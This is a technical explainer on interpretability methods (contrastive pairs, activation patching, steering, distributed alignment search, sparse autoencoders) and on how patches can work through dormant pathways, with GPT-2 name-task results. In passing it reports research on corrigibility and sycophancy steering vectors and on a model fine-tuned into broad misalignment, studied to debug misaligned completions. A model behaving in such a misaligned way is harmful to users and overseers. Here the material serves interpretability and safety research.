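# Dormant features and contrastive pairs: when changing a feature changes behaviour but the model does not use it

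## How paired prompts and perturbations are used to find features

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. In language models, they often look for features, which are quantities inside the model that track some property of the text, such as the city a landmark is in or whether a request is harmful. A common method is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one property, find which of its internal numbers also differ, then change those numbers and observe the output. If the output changes as expected, researchers tend to conclude that the model uses the feature. This conclusion can be wrong because, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the change can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that does almost nothing when the model runs undisturbed.

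The method requires reading and overwriting a model's internal activations, so most published experiments use small models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama models are common choices, and all are far less capable than the systems most people now use.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, at every token position. Makelov and colleagues illustrate their argument with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model with the relevant knowledge completes with "Paris" and "Rome". After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token, "in", into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A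 higher logit means a more probable next token.

On the way there, each layer adds to a running sum. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at one token position as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of the attention part of layer $l$, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_l$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Information in it can bypass a layer, so layer 10 can read what layer 7 wrote even if the MLP in layer 8 does nothing with it.

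An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream. In GPT-2 Small the residual stream holds 768 numbers per position. $W_{in}$ expands them to 3,072, and $W_{out}$ brings the 3,072 back down to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are an activation as well, and researchers search for features there too. But a linear map from 3,072 dimensions to 768 has to lose something. As Makelov and colleagues point out, at least 2,304 dimensions of the middle activation lie in the null space of $W_{out}$, so that any change within them leaves the layer's output exactly as it was.

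### Why researchers look for directions

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations. The value of an activation $h$ along it is the projection $p = v^\top h$, a single number. If a model encoded "Paris rather than Rome" as a direction, the projection would be high on the Eiffel Tower prompt and low on the Colosseum prompt.

The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to a 2013 finding that the word vector for "king" minus that for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect something similar in language models. Networks consist largely of linear maps with a constant added, which can manipulate a feature on a direction with little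 distortion. They also repeatedly rescale their activations, which disturbs a vector's length more than its direction.

The evidence that features are directions is mixed, and it depends on what one counts as the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that read its activations told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Other features do not fit on a line. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they add in a spiral. The strong claim that every feature is a direction is therefore almost certainly false. The weaker claim that some are has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and many papers assume it because their tools need it. For a property with two values, such as Paris or Rome, the assumption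 is a reasonable place to start.

### Getting a candidate from contrastive pairs

A contrastive pair is two inputs that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs like "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's should cancel whatever the two prompts share.

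Subtracting the activations of paired prompts never completely removes information unrelated to the intended feature. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, but also in country, age, shape and building material. In their multiple-choice prompts, Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by whether the prompt ended in "A" or "B", regardless of the behaviour. Randomising which letter goes with the behaviour deals with that confounder, but others may be harder to notice.

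The simplest way to turn pairs into a candidate is the difference of means. One averages the activations on each side and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Rescaling the result to unit length then gives a direction. The calculation only requires running the model on each prompt and does not use the model's output. The direction therefore describes where the activations differ, but does not show whether any later layer uses that difference.

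Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead selects directions by their effect on the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hypothesis about a variable the model might compute, such as the landmark's city, and about what the model should output if that variable took its value from another prompt. The method rotates the activation into a new set of axes, copies the coordinates on some of those axes from the other prompt, rotates back and lets the model finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the output matches the hypothesis, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is the fraction of pairs on which the output matches.

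On a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal), DAS scored 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 60%. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on randomly initialised networks, which perform the task at chance. It failed when the hidden layer was small, but its score began to rise as the hidden layer grew to orders of magnitude more dimensions than the 16 of the input. With a large enough hidden layer, the search finds ways to manipulate the output of a network that cannot do the task.

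Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a list of candidate features. An SAE is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. Each item on the list is called a latent, and it has its own direction and, for each activation, a strength that is zero or positive. To find features with contrastive pairs, researchers run the SAE on the activations from both prompts in each pair and select the latents whose strengths differ most.

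The order of subtraction and SAE decomposition matters. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tested putting a difference-of-means vector directly through an SAE. The vector came from prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The most active latent had a strength of 95.04. The same latent was also the most active for a vector of zeros, at 89.06, so the result mostly reflected the SAE's built-in offset. The SAE also could not represent the 51.2% of relevant latents that were stronger on the negative prompts, because strengths cannot go below zero. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi propose decomposing each side first and then subtracting.

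A large difference in strength still need not have any effect on the output. One could set each latent in turn to its value from the other prompt and measure what happens, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with an SAE of two million latents, and each would need its own run. Ranking by gradient gets around this. If $s$ is the output score of interest, say the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", the effect of changing a latent from $a$ to $a'$ is approximately

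$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Marks and colleagues explain that two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent at once. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the gradient changes much between the two values.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of OpenAI, compared the two kinds of selection. They used a model that fine-tuning on inaccurate health information had made broadly misaligned. Using pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, they ranked latents by a version of the formula above that uses each latent's distance from its average value. They also selected the latents whose activation differed most between this model and an aligned one. The top 100 by gradient ranking contained more latents that could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They also warn against using the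 gradient alone, because it identifies latents that could cause a completion. Multiplying the gradient by the activation difference identifies those that were also active and so, to a first approximation, did cause it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, sort methods by whether they use the effect of the intervention to choose a direction. A difference of means is computed without using that effect, while distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises it directly. Because a DAS direction is trained to change the output, finding that it does so on new prompts shows only that it generalises.

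### Patching and steering

Activation patching is the standard way to test a candidate location in the model. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activation at that location, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the stored activation substituted there. If the model now outputs "Paris", the location seems to matter for recalling the city.

In an early variant, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored one activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

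Replacing the entire activation in this way is whole-state patching. Subspace patching replaces only its value along one direction, or a few. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two projections on $v$, the patched activation is

$$act_B^{patched} = act_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

If $p_A$ is 4 and $p_B$ is −1, the patch adds $5v$, which raises the projection on the Colosseum prompt from −1 to 4, its value on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The patch leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

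Steering adds a multiple of the direction without consulting a second prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Both formulas move the activation along $v$, but they set the distance differently. In a patch, the pair of prompts determines the distance, and the projection ends at a value that a real prompt produced. If the two prompts have the same projection, the patch does nothing. In steering, the experimenter picks $\alpha$, and the activation moves by the same amount whatever its projection was before, so the projection can end up beyond any value the model produces by itself. The same $\alpha$ can also be a small change in one layer and a large one in another, because the typical length of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of that typical length.

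### From tracking and control to use

Steering works at least some of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues added their corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect, and in the wrong direction, moving the score from 0.63 to 0.60. Raj repeated the exercise on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the vectors clearly outperformed both random vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

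Even when a feature tracks a concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour, the model may not use the feature to produce that behaviour. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) argue that "control is not the same as mechanism", and they test use separately, with feature values taken from matched prompts. Their distinction seems right, because a perturbation shows what the model does once someone has set the feature to a certain value, while use concerns what the model does without intervention. A larger effect does not establish use, although Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers commonly read it as stronger evidence.

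What does a successful patch establish, then? Makelov and colleagues name two properties that $v$ must have. It must correlate with the concept, so that $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ; otherwise there is nothing to copy. And it must have the power to change the output, which a direction in the null space of $W_{out}$, for instance, lacks. The gradient approximation puts both into one line. Let $s$ now be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and $g$ its gradient with respect to the activation. To first order, the patch changes $s$ by

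$$(p_A - p_B)\,(g^\top v)$$

If either factor is zero, the patch fails.

A large product can come from two different components of $v$, even though the same $v$ appears in both factors. Because $v$ lives in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it can be split into components at right angles to each other. The two prompts might differ along one component while the later layers respond to another. The formula therefore doesn't establish that one feature both carries the city and determines the answer, and Makelov and colleagues argue that the correlation and the power to change the output can come from unrelated directions.

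## What makes a direction dormant

Makelov and colleagues call one of the two directions causally disconnected and the other dormant. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but that difference does not affect later layers. A change along the dormant direction would affect later layers, but both prompts have the same value there. Patching along either direction alone does not change the model's answer, while patching along a mixture of them can change it from "Rome" to "Paris".

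### The definitions

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on an input $x$, and let $U$ be a subspace of the activations at one site, such as a single direction. Write $u_x$ for the part of $x$'s activation that lies in $U$, and $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x)$ for the output on $x$ after an experimenter replaces that part with $u$. The subspace is causally disconnected if

$$M_{U \leftarrow u'}(x) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } u' \in U$$

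The null space of an MLP layer's $W_{out}$ is the standard example.

The definition of dormancy also needs a distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$. The subspace is dormant if

$$M_{U \leftarrow u_y}(x) \approx M(x) \quad \text{with high probability over } x, y \sim \mathcal{D}$$

while some other value $u'$ would change the output substantially. Here $u_y$ always comes from another real input, whereas $u'$ can be any value, including one that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues put no numbers on "approximately", "high probability" or "substantially", so dormancy is a matter of degree.

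Whether a direction is dormant also depends on the inputs. Suppose a direction in a model encodes the language of the text. Its value hardly changes across a few hundred English prompts about landmarks, so copying it from one prompt to another does nothing, and the direction is dormant. If the set also includes French prompts, copying the value from a French prompt to an English one could turn "London" into "Londres", even though the model is the same. A claim that a direction is dormant is therefore incomplete unless it names the inputs, because the direction may be important on another set of contrastive pairs.

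Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, similarly define hidden pathways as units, directions or subcircuits that are inactive on natural activations in a given context, but become active and influence behaviour under an intervention. They add that the effect of an intervention can depend on the context. In one of their constructed networks, a perturbed activation gives class A when a coordinate that varies with the context is below 0.75, and class C when it is above 0.75. Without the perturbation, the weights imply that the coordinate has to pass 1.25 before the network outputs class C. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values of this coordinate would miss the switch to class C.

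A direction can be dormant because its value is constant, which leaves nothing to copy. But its value can also vary, provided that it stays in a region where the output doesn't respond. A ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has such a region. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used ReLU units to plant dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit computes

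$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input of an MLP layer and $u$ is a unit vector. They set the threshold $b$ to the highest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The projection on $u$ differs from prompt to prompt, but the unit outputs zero on all of them. A value slightly beyond the natural range switches it on.

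### Dead latents and backup components

Sparse autoencoders often have dead latents, whose strength is zero on every input. Being dead is a property of the autoencoder, which the model doesn't use when it runs. Dormancy depends on how the model itself responds to a direction, and a dormant direction can stop being dormant when the inputs change.

An inactive latent is not necessarily dead either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a latent in a toy model that never fired on samples of one feature, although its direction matched that feature with a cosine of 0.9997, up to sign. It fired on every sample of another feature. The paper explains that the toy model stored the two features at opposite ends of one axis, and the autoencoder learned one latent for that axis. Anyone who looked only at samples of the first feature would have thought the latent was dead.

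Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which are normally inactive on a task but become active when an experimenter removes or alters another part of the model. Unlike dormant pathways, they are activated by the model's own computation, without anyone writing a value into them. If a backup takes over after an ablation, the behaviour survives, so the ablated part looks less important than it was. Dormant pathways cause the opposite mistake of overestimating a part's importance.

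### How one direction drives the other

Let $c$ be a disconnected unit vector and $d$ a dormant unit vector at right angles to it. The mixed direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(c + d)$$

where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it unit length. Suppose the two prompts have exactly the same value along $d$, and let $\Delta = c^\top(act_A - act_B)$ be their difference along $c$. A patch along $v$ begins with the two projections. The terms in $d$ cancel when one subtracts them, which leaves

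$$p_A - p_B = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The patch then adds this multiple of $v$ to the activation on prompt B. Because $v$ contains both $c$ and $d$, the activation moves along both:

$$act_B^{patched} = act_B + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,c + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,d$$

If the site is the middle of an MLP layer, the last step is to multiply by $W_{out}$. Since $W_{out}\,c = 0$, the layer's output becomes

$$W_{out}\,act_B^{patched} = W_{out}\,act_B + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,W_{out}\,d$$

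The prompts differ along $c$ but not along $d$, so the size of the change comes entirely from $c$. Variation along $c$ does not affect the model's behaviour, so the patch has an effect only because it turns that variation into movement along $d$.

The factor of one half is a product of two losses. Only $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the difference along $c$ shows up in the projection on $v$, and only $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the resulting movement along $v$ goes into $d$. With unequal parts, $v = c\cos\alpha + d\sin\alpha$, the movement along $d$ is

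$$\Delta \cos\alpha \sin\alpha = \frac{\Delta}{2}\sin 2\alpha$$

The movement along $d$ is largest at 45 degrees, so Makelov and colleagues expect the strongest patches of this type to contain the two directions in equal parts. The parts don't have to be exactly equal, though. At 10 degrees, $v$ is almost entirely disconnected, but the movement along $d$ is still $0.17\Delta$, about a third of the maximum.

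Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the same value of $1/2$ using the gradient. In their two-dimensional example, the prompts differ by $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of the output score is $(0, 1)$. To first order, copying the whole state does not change the score, but copying only along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by $1/2$. This is the product $(p_A - p_B)(g^\top v)$ from the previous section, with each factor equal to $1/\sqrt{2}$.

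Patching more than one dimension does not prevent this effect. The patched subspace can include extra directions along which the prompts have the same value, and the patch leaves the activation unchanged along those directions. The effect vanishes only if the subspace includes the disconnected and dormant parts as separate dimensions, because the patch then copies each part's own value.

Steering doesn't even need the disconnected direction. Because the experimenter sets the distance, adding $\alpha d$ activates the dormant direction immediately.

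### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A linear network takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them into one output:

$$h = x\,w_1, \quad y = w_2^\top h, \quad w_1 = (1, 0, 1), \quad w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$$

The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$, so the network copies its input through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ equals the input but has an output weight of zero, which makes it disconnected. The unit $h_2$ has the largest output weight but is zero on every input, which makes it dormant.

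We now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x' = 5$. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$.

| Direction patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

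The two projections onto $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the direction by their difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding this to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

The output is the same as after patching $h_3$, yet $h_3$ still has its old value of 1. The other 4 comes from $h_2$, a unit that is zero whenever the network runs undisturbed. Nor is the match an accident of the numbers 1 and 5. For any $x$ and $x'$ the patched state is

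$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $x'$. Someone who compared only outputs could test as many pairs as they liked without telling the mixed direction from $h_3$. The exact match does depend on the output weight of 2, which makes up for the factor of one half. With a weight of 1, the patched output would be 3.

In this example, $h_2$ is zero for every input, so its dormancy doesn't depend on the choice of inputs. In a language model, however, researchers can usually show only that a direction is dormant on the prompts they tried.

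### Two active directions that cancel

The last three rows of the table describe the same network using different directions. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output from 1 to 5, and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it from 1 to −3. These two directions span the same plane as $h_1$ and $h_2$, so patching both together gives the state $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1 because the effects of +4 and −4 cancel.

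They cancel in the undisturbed network as well. On an input $x$, the projection on each of the two directions is $x/\sqrt{2}$. The output weights along them are $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$. Written in these coordinates, the output is

$$y = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} + x = x - x + x$$

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, use this form to argue that the network copies its input in two ways. On this reading, two directions carry the input and make equal and opposite contributions to the output, and patching along one of them stops the contributions from cancelling. No direction in the plane is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that the sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction always form a pair that cancels.

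Applied to single directions, the definitions give different answers for different choices of axes. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, but the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is not, since swapping its natural values between inputs moves the output from 1 to 5. The definitions also apply to the plane as a whole. Swapping the plane's natural values never changes the output, while writing an unnatural value such as $h_2 = 2$ does. The plane is therefore dormant whichever axes we choose, so calling the plane dormant seems safer than calling a single direction dormant.

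Makelov and colleagues take the change of axes further by rotating all three coordinates, so that the new axes are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. The axis $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ is at right angles to $w_2$, so it is disconnected. The axis $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ is at right angles to $w_1$, so it is zero on every input, but it has a weight in the output and is therefore dormant. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ now does the copying, and $h_3$, which did it before, is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. We cannot tell from linear algebra alone which direction the network really uses. In a language model, the same rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream. The later dispute over the word "illusion" is partly about whether that is a reason to reject the rotation.

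### Which search methods are exposed

A patch can activate a dormant direction only if the patched direction has a component along the dormant one. How likely this is depends on how the patched direction is chosen.

DAS is the most exposed to dormant components, because its training can add them. Suppose that a researcher has access only to $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the three-unit network and trains a direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ to turn an output of 1 into 5. The patch changes the output by $4\sin 2\alpha$. If training starts at $h_1$, where $\alpha = 0$, the change is zero but its slope is not, so the first gradient step tilts the direction towards $h_2$. Training continues until $\alpha$ reaches 45 degrees. Although $h_2$ is zero on every training example, training adds it to the direction because the objective rewards the output it produces.

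Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect, as DAS does with its usual cross-entropy loss, and target-aimed if it is lowest at a chosen effect. Choosing a target doesn't by itself remove the exposure. In the three-unit example, the change from 1 to 5 is a target of +4, which the search can reach only at 45 degrees. To remove the exposure, the target would have to be zero, which is the effect of copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together.

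Liu and Chen's planted pathways provide a test in language models. One of their tasks, the gender task, uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model continues with "he" or "she". They trained DAS on models that contained the pathways. For three of the four pathway designs, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task, in every model from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. This result shows what training does when strong dormant pathways are present, but does not measure how common they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. That check cannot detect a pathway whose units all stay within range, so dormant pathways may be more common than the figure suggests.

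A direction taken straight from the gradient needs different treatment in patching and steering. If $v$ is the gradient rescaled to unit length, patching along it has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state, so the patch does nothing where the model transmits nothing through the site. Steering lacks this safeguard because the gradient can point along a dormant direction, and the experimenter can push the activation any distance along it.

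Selecting SAE latents by how much their strengths differ across the pairs excludes those that stay constant. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes such a filter, which keeps latents that are active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a set of negative prompts. Ranking by gradient alone would include constant latents. Even when a latent passes the filter, setting it far above its usual strength can give the model activations unlike those it normally has. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

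The difference of means has a protection that follows from its definition. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations on the two sets of prompts, which need not be paired, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains. Take any direction $d$ on which the two averages agree. Then

$$d^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = d^\top\mu_+ - d^\top\mu_- = 0$$

so the difference of means has no component along $d$. A direction whose value is constant across the inputs always meets this condition. In the three-unit network, the difference between the states for 5 and 1 is $(4, 0, 4)$, which leaves out $h_2$. With access only to $h_1$ and $h_2$, the method would return $h_1$, and patching along it would correctly have no effect.

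With real data the protection is incomplete. Two averages from a finite sample are never exactly equal, so the vector will have a small component $\varepsilon$ along the dormant direction $d$. Steering with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by $\alpha\varepsilon$ along $d$. This shift may be negligible at ordinary strengths, but it grows in proportion to $\alpha$, as does any overshoot along directions the model does use. Excessive strength is therefore one of the method's main risks.

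The argument does not apply to dormancy that depends on a threshold, because a unit's average input can differ between the classes while the unit stays silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that shows this, with two inputs from class A and two from class B. One hidden ReLU unit receives 0 on both class A inputs, and −1 and −2 on the class B inputs, so it is silent on all four, yet its average input differs by 1.5 between the classes. They then add the difference of means, at a strength of exactly 1, to each class B input. On the first, the unit's input rises from −1 to 0.5, and the unit switches on and alone produces the answer "class A", which makes it a hidden pathway. On the second, the unit's input rises only to −0.5, so it stays silent, and the answer changes through a natural pathway, a different unit that is also active on a real class A input.

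The other main risk is a property that varies along with the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a simple example. If the prompts for "young" mostly describe women and those for "old" mostly describe men, the resulting age direction also changes the gender of the person in the image. Gender is not dormant in these prompts, since it varies between the two sides and the model may well use it.

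Such contamination can dominate the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The examples either had a natural mix of topics or were skewed, with about 90% from one group of topics. For vectors computed by subtracting the overall mean, the skew lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. These vectors' cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so they pointed mostly in that direction. Removing the topic component using the true topic labels raised the score back to 0.583.

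The labels of a task can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a vector that contrasts a model's correct and incorrect answers about whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If most of the errors fall in one class, the vector also contains the difference between the two labels, and it can act by pushing the model towards one of them. Balancing the classes among both the correct and the incorrect answers cancels this difference.

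## Dormant pathways found in GPT-2

In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues published the first two demonstrations of dormant pathways in trained language models. They studied a name-prediction task in GPT-2 Small and factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A shorter version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, with Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, added as an author. These results are about small, old models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and even the XL version has only 1.5 billion parameters. But other researchers had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small performs the name task, so Makelov and colleagues could compare a patch with those findings.

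### The name task and its circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete prompts like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", which the prompt repeats. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such prompts. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of them.

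Each attention layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that performs most of the task. Four of them, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, write a signal to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Three others, the Name Mover heads in layers 9 and 10, read this signal there. The signal steers their attention away from the repeated name, and they copy the other name to the output.

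The main part of the signal encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Since this position has only two values, a single direction might well encode it. Makelov and colleagues looked for that direction with contrastive pairs that swap the two names in the opening clause, so that "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary" while John remains the giver. The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts. But if a patch replaces one prompt's position signal with the other's, the Name Mover heads should attend to the wrong name, and the model should answer "John".

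They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the MLP in layer 8. The MLP was a good place to look for a dormant pathway because it comes after all the S-Inhibition heads and before all the Name Mover heads. Its input therefore includes the position signal, and its output goes into the stream from which the Name Movers read. Yet the model does not seem to need this MLP for the task. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLP layers one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the first one was removed. This evidence was not conclusive, since the model could not do the task when all the later MLP layers were removed together, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate the MLPs further.

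### The direction in the layer-8 MLP

To measure a patch, Makelov and colleagues used the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, which averages about 3.3 on their test prompts. Their main metric is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference with the patch}}{\text{logit difference without it}}$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0%, one that lowers the difference from 3.3 to 1.65 scores 50%, and one that makes the two names equally likely scores 100%. Above 100%, the wrong name is more likely than the right one. A negative score means the patch increased the difference in favour of the right name. The reported scores are averages over many prompts. Makelov and colleagues also report the interchange accuracy, the share of patches that switch the more likely name from the right one to the wrong one.

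They trained a direction with DAS on the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP at the last token, using several hundred pairs of prompts. The training rewarded a patch for changing the preferred name when the two prompts differed in name order, and for preserving it when they did not. Patching along this direction gave an FLDD of 46.7%, which alone would suggest that the MLP carries a good part of the position signal.

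The null-space check tests this reading by splitting the trained direction into a part inside the null space of $W_{out}$ and a part at right angles to it. If the model uses the direction, dropping the null-space part should make little difference, but the FLDD fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The null-space part alone necessarily gave 0%, because $W_{out}$ maps it to zero. Patching the MLP's whole state gave −8%, a slight increase in the model's preference for the right name, while patching only the value along the trained direction removed almost half of that preference.

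Other measurements fit the mechanism derived in the previous section. The null-space part of the trained direction has a length of about 0.65 and the other part about 0.75. The product of these lengths is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. A random direction would split less evenly, into lengths of about 0.87 and 0.5, because the null space takes up three quarters of the dimensions. The null-space part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the other part. The other part is therefore only approximately dormant, which is why it still has an effect of 13.5% when patched alone.

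Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. This contribution normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, but the patch makes the dependence strong and reverses its sign. The patched layer thus sends the Name Movers a position signal that it hardly sends without the patch.

The patch had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, so it usually reduced the model's preference for the right name without reversing it. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component can rarely reverse the answer in a circuit where four heads write the position signal and three read it. They add that three components with an effect of this size would reverse it. This is a fair argument for a graded metric, but the case depends on using one, because counting only flipped answers would have shown little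 effect from the layer-8 MLP.

### The direction in the residual stream

The search in the residual stream gave a different result. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction there in the same way and compared it with one obtained without DAS. For the second direction, they took the difference between the Name Mover heads' attention scores for the two names, computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream after layer 8, and averaged the gradient over the three heads and many prompts. A small change to the residual stream shifts the heads' attention from one name to the other most strongly when it is made along this direction.

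The null-space check needs adjusting here because Makelov and colleagues found that every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. They instead used the matrices with which the three Name Mover heads read the last token. Each head reads 64 dimensions, so together they read 192 of the 768, and the remaining 576 serve as the null space.

| Patch | MLP: FLDD | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: FLDD | Residual stream: answers flipped |
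|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

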